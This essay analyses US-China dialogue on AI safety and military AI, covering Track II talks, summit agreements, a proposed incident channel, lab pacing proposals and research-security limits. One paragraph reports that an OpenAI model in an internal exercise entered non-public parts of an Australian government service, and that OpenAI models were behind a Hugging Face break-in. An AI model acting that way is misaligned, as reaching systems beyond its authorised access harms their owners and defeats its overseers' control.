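The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it, and the two teams met quietly in neutral countries. The dialogue continued through a pandemic and a change of US president. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman drew on his seven years as a participant to discuss why the two sides should keep talking while they compete.

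Its members are closer to security policy than most of the computer scientists in IDAIS. They also respond to each other's work. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking AI risks in a hierarchy, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS took up the idea as a rigorous way to begin official talks. This exchange shows only that one group of experts influenced another.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the statement as the product of a year of "grinding diplomacy" between the governments. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, so it was China that changed its position. The dialogue's participants had discussed such problems for five years by the time of the Lima meeting and may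 have helped to make the idea familiar in Beijing, but nobody has published a document that shows it.

The sentence also covers only the decision to fire, not the warning systems and analysis on which a leader would base that decision. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute regards the sentence as an important point of agreement, but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

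### Official steps, from Lima to Shenzhen

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Their leaders took up AI three times in 2026.

| Meeting | In writing | Known only from remarks | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
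| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | How the two sides reached the wording | A definition of control and a way to check it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A Tsinghua report records an agreement to start intergovernmental talks | American hopes for guardrails on the most powerful models | Any limit on either country's AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The American agenda for the dialogue | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
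| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for coordination on safety and for human control of AI | A deal to keep humans in military decisions | An agreed text on military AI |

In May, the two countries agreed to talk. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) describes "constructive exchanges" between the leaders and a decision to launch a dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, hoped to go further and build American practices and values into rules for AI, then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted that talks would happen if China were ahead. His doubt fits the models of an AI race in which the leader has more room to pause, but a Chinese official could easily hear an offer for China to accept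 American rules while it is behind.

In September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, with AI in seventh place. It provides for a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries are also to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

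The American fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), closely matches China's list but calls the technology "super intelligence", a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably only reflects President Trump's taste in names, but it would matter if a later text applied to "super intelligence" and one side argued that an ordinary model did not qualify.

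The agenda is less clear. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's summary listed neither. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

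The officials in charge are also an odd match. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted the first exchange as part of the September trade consultations. In China's foreign ministry, the arms control department handles AI, while the United States has no single office for it. Placing the talks with trade officials probably got them started sooner, because those officials were already meeting. It also makes the talks easier for either side to suspend in a quarrel over tariffs.

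The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced the boldest claim but the least written text. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". A rule for every military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a computer blocking a cyberattack, but one limited to major operations would cover almost nothing that armies now delegate to machines.

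China's account does not make clear which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes the line on AI to Xi alone, as something the two countries should do, and does not mention military uses, the dialogue or the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Until one of them does, it is best to treat the agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation.

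### Whether the September proposals had any effect

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals modelled on nuclear arms control. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure, because the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Jiang proposed red lines against AI deciding alone to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries would not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy.

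An incident channel followed within the month. The order of events suggests influence, and AsiaOne describes the dialogue's work as helping to inform official discussions. But two weeks is very little time for a published paper to change a summit, and such a channel is an obvious idea. The experts may have passed it on privately earlier, though outsiders cannot check this. Their more unusual suggestions would be better evidence of influence, but none appears in an official text. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, and Bessent's wording in November was loose in the way Jiang's definition was meant to prevent.

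The usual precedent for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. They exchange short, formatted messages around the clock, mostly notifications that arms control treaties require. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) argues that agreeing on a format could force Washington and Beijing to think through the technical questions they have avoided. She says the main weakness of the comparison is that the superpowers were reporting on weapons they owned, whereas companies run frontier AI, so a government may not know about an incident it would need to report.

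That has already happened with a friendly country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI was also slow to recognise that its own models were behind the Hugging Face break-in the following month. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. The channel therefore needs to be backed by a domestic law requiring developers to report such incidents quickly to their own government.

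Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks nobody in the Chinese system will respond until the top leadership has decided on a position, which may take days. A written alert would partly avoid this delay, because the officer who receives it does not have to improvise an answer. But it would help only if a commander facing a fast-moving attack believed it.

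Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes all this as confidence-building rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. That seems right, because nothing the governments have agreed would slow AI development or change who leads it. But scientists who want a limit later could use the channel now to draft a definition of an incident, which both governments left out. The work is technical, and the definition would contain the kind of distinctive detail that makes scientists' influence easier to trace.

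### Company employees and the heads of laboratories

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Al-Sayed cites this call as one reason AI was a timely subject for the September summit. But the Trump administration criticised developers for "doomerism" and for proposing "globalist governance", and the summit produced no pacing tools.

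The executives' support has conditions. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one, and he opposed a general pause. Later that month Anthropic itself promised to wait 14 days. The difference roughly measures how much longer a company says it would wait if its competitors had to wait too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leading laboratory loses little from a delay that also holds back everyone behind it, but it does not show that the delay is a bad idea.

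Unlike the university scientists in IDAIS, employees do the work themselves, like the biologists of 1974. But those biologists chose their own experiments and could stop them the same day. Engineers at an AI company work on what their employer assigns, often under a confidentiality agreement and with much of their wealth in company shares. If one team refuses a project, a manager can give it to another. The letter's signers asked their government to act and did not promise to stop anything themselves.

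Employees' objections have had mixed results. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 colleagues in the American bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan without first offering terms. The petition went through military channels, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before Hiroshima. In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, which applied AI to military drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

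An open letter to Washington also addresses only one of the two governments. Organising a similar appeal to Beijing would be far riskier for a Chinese engineer, so the lack of one would be little evidence of what Chinese engineers think. American employees can hardly negotiate with Chinese counterparts either, because their employers and both governments would regard the talks as a leak of trade secrets.

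Company staff are a poor replacement for university scientists as conveners, but they could do things that professors cannot. They know which limits would stop a training run and which a clever colleague would evade. If a large share of the people who can carry out such a run declared in advance that they would not work past an agreed limit, their employers would have to take that into account. University scientists would still be needed to take the limit to their counterparts in the rival state, which depends on their being able to meet.

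### Limits on contact between American and Chinese scientists

The United States restricts exports of AI chips and other technology to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best AI chip that Chinese buyers could license. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. The rules also cover conversations. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, the law treats it as an export to China.

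US research security measures also restrict or discourage work with Chinese scientists. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted academics over ties to China, and several of the prosecutions failed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2023), a survey of 1,304 American researchers of Chinese descent, found that 72% did not feel safe as academics. In the life sciences, the July 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any research in China.

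China has also been restricting exchange with other countries. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and it required exporters of the listed technologies to register in advance until the final list takes effect. In 2023 it broadened its anti-espionage law and restricted foreign access to a major database of Chinese research. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Under the current five-year plan, the country is to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Foreign cooperation is still welcome when it serves that goal, which makes it harder for a Chinese scientist to justify a meeting meant to slow research down.

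Both governments have a serious security case. A visitor to a laboratory learns things that no paper contains, such as which methods failed. Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, so an honest Chinese scientist may be unable to keep a confidence. The Soviet germ weapons programme used the same Academy institutes that received American guests. Safety research is also hard to separate from other research. A developer who tests whether a model can design a virus also learns how to improve the model. Chip controls may even help an agreement, since they limit the number of groups able to build frontier AI.

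The case against the limits is that they also stop exchanges that would make both countries safer, and that they let China dismiss talk of safety as a pretext. Chinese officials already argue that AI safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers. Isolation also makes each side worse at judging the other, as it did with the French fission researchers of 1939.

A protected area of exchange has a precedent in nuclear weapons work, which is more secret than AI. In the mid-1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on verifying arms control and guarding nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting such material at an institute in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the programme ended. Critics saw the accusations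 as proof that such contact was reckless, although methods for securing plutonium are different from warhead designs. The two governments later resumed cooperation on nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016. A protected area can evidently survive a scandal only if officials have defined what it covers beforehand and are willing to defend it.

American rules generally exempt published research, and China's draft rules exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. AI scientists in both countries can therefore already discuss published test methods, definitions of an incident and ways to verify a limit. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

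The difficulty is in sharing the unpublished results and unreleased models that a joint test would need. A Chinese laboratory might need a licence from Beijing to take a restricted model abroad for such a test, and its American counterparts might need one from Washington. The two governments could approve a short list of subjects and participants, and promise not to prosecute anyone who stays within it. The list would exclude methods for training stronger models. Some information would leak anyway, and both governments would have to decide in advance how much they could tolerate, because the first leak would give opponents in either capital a reason to end the whole arrangement.
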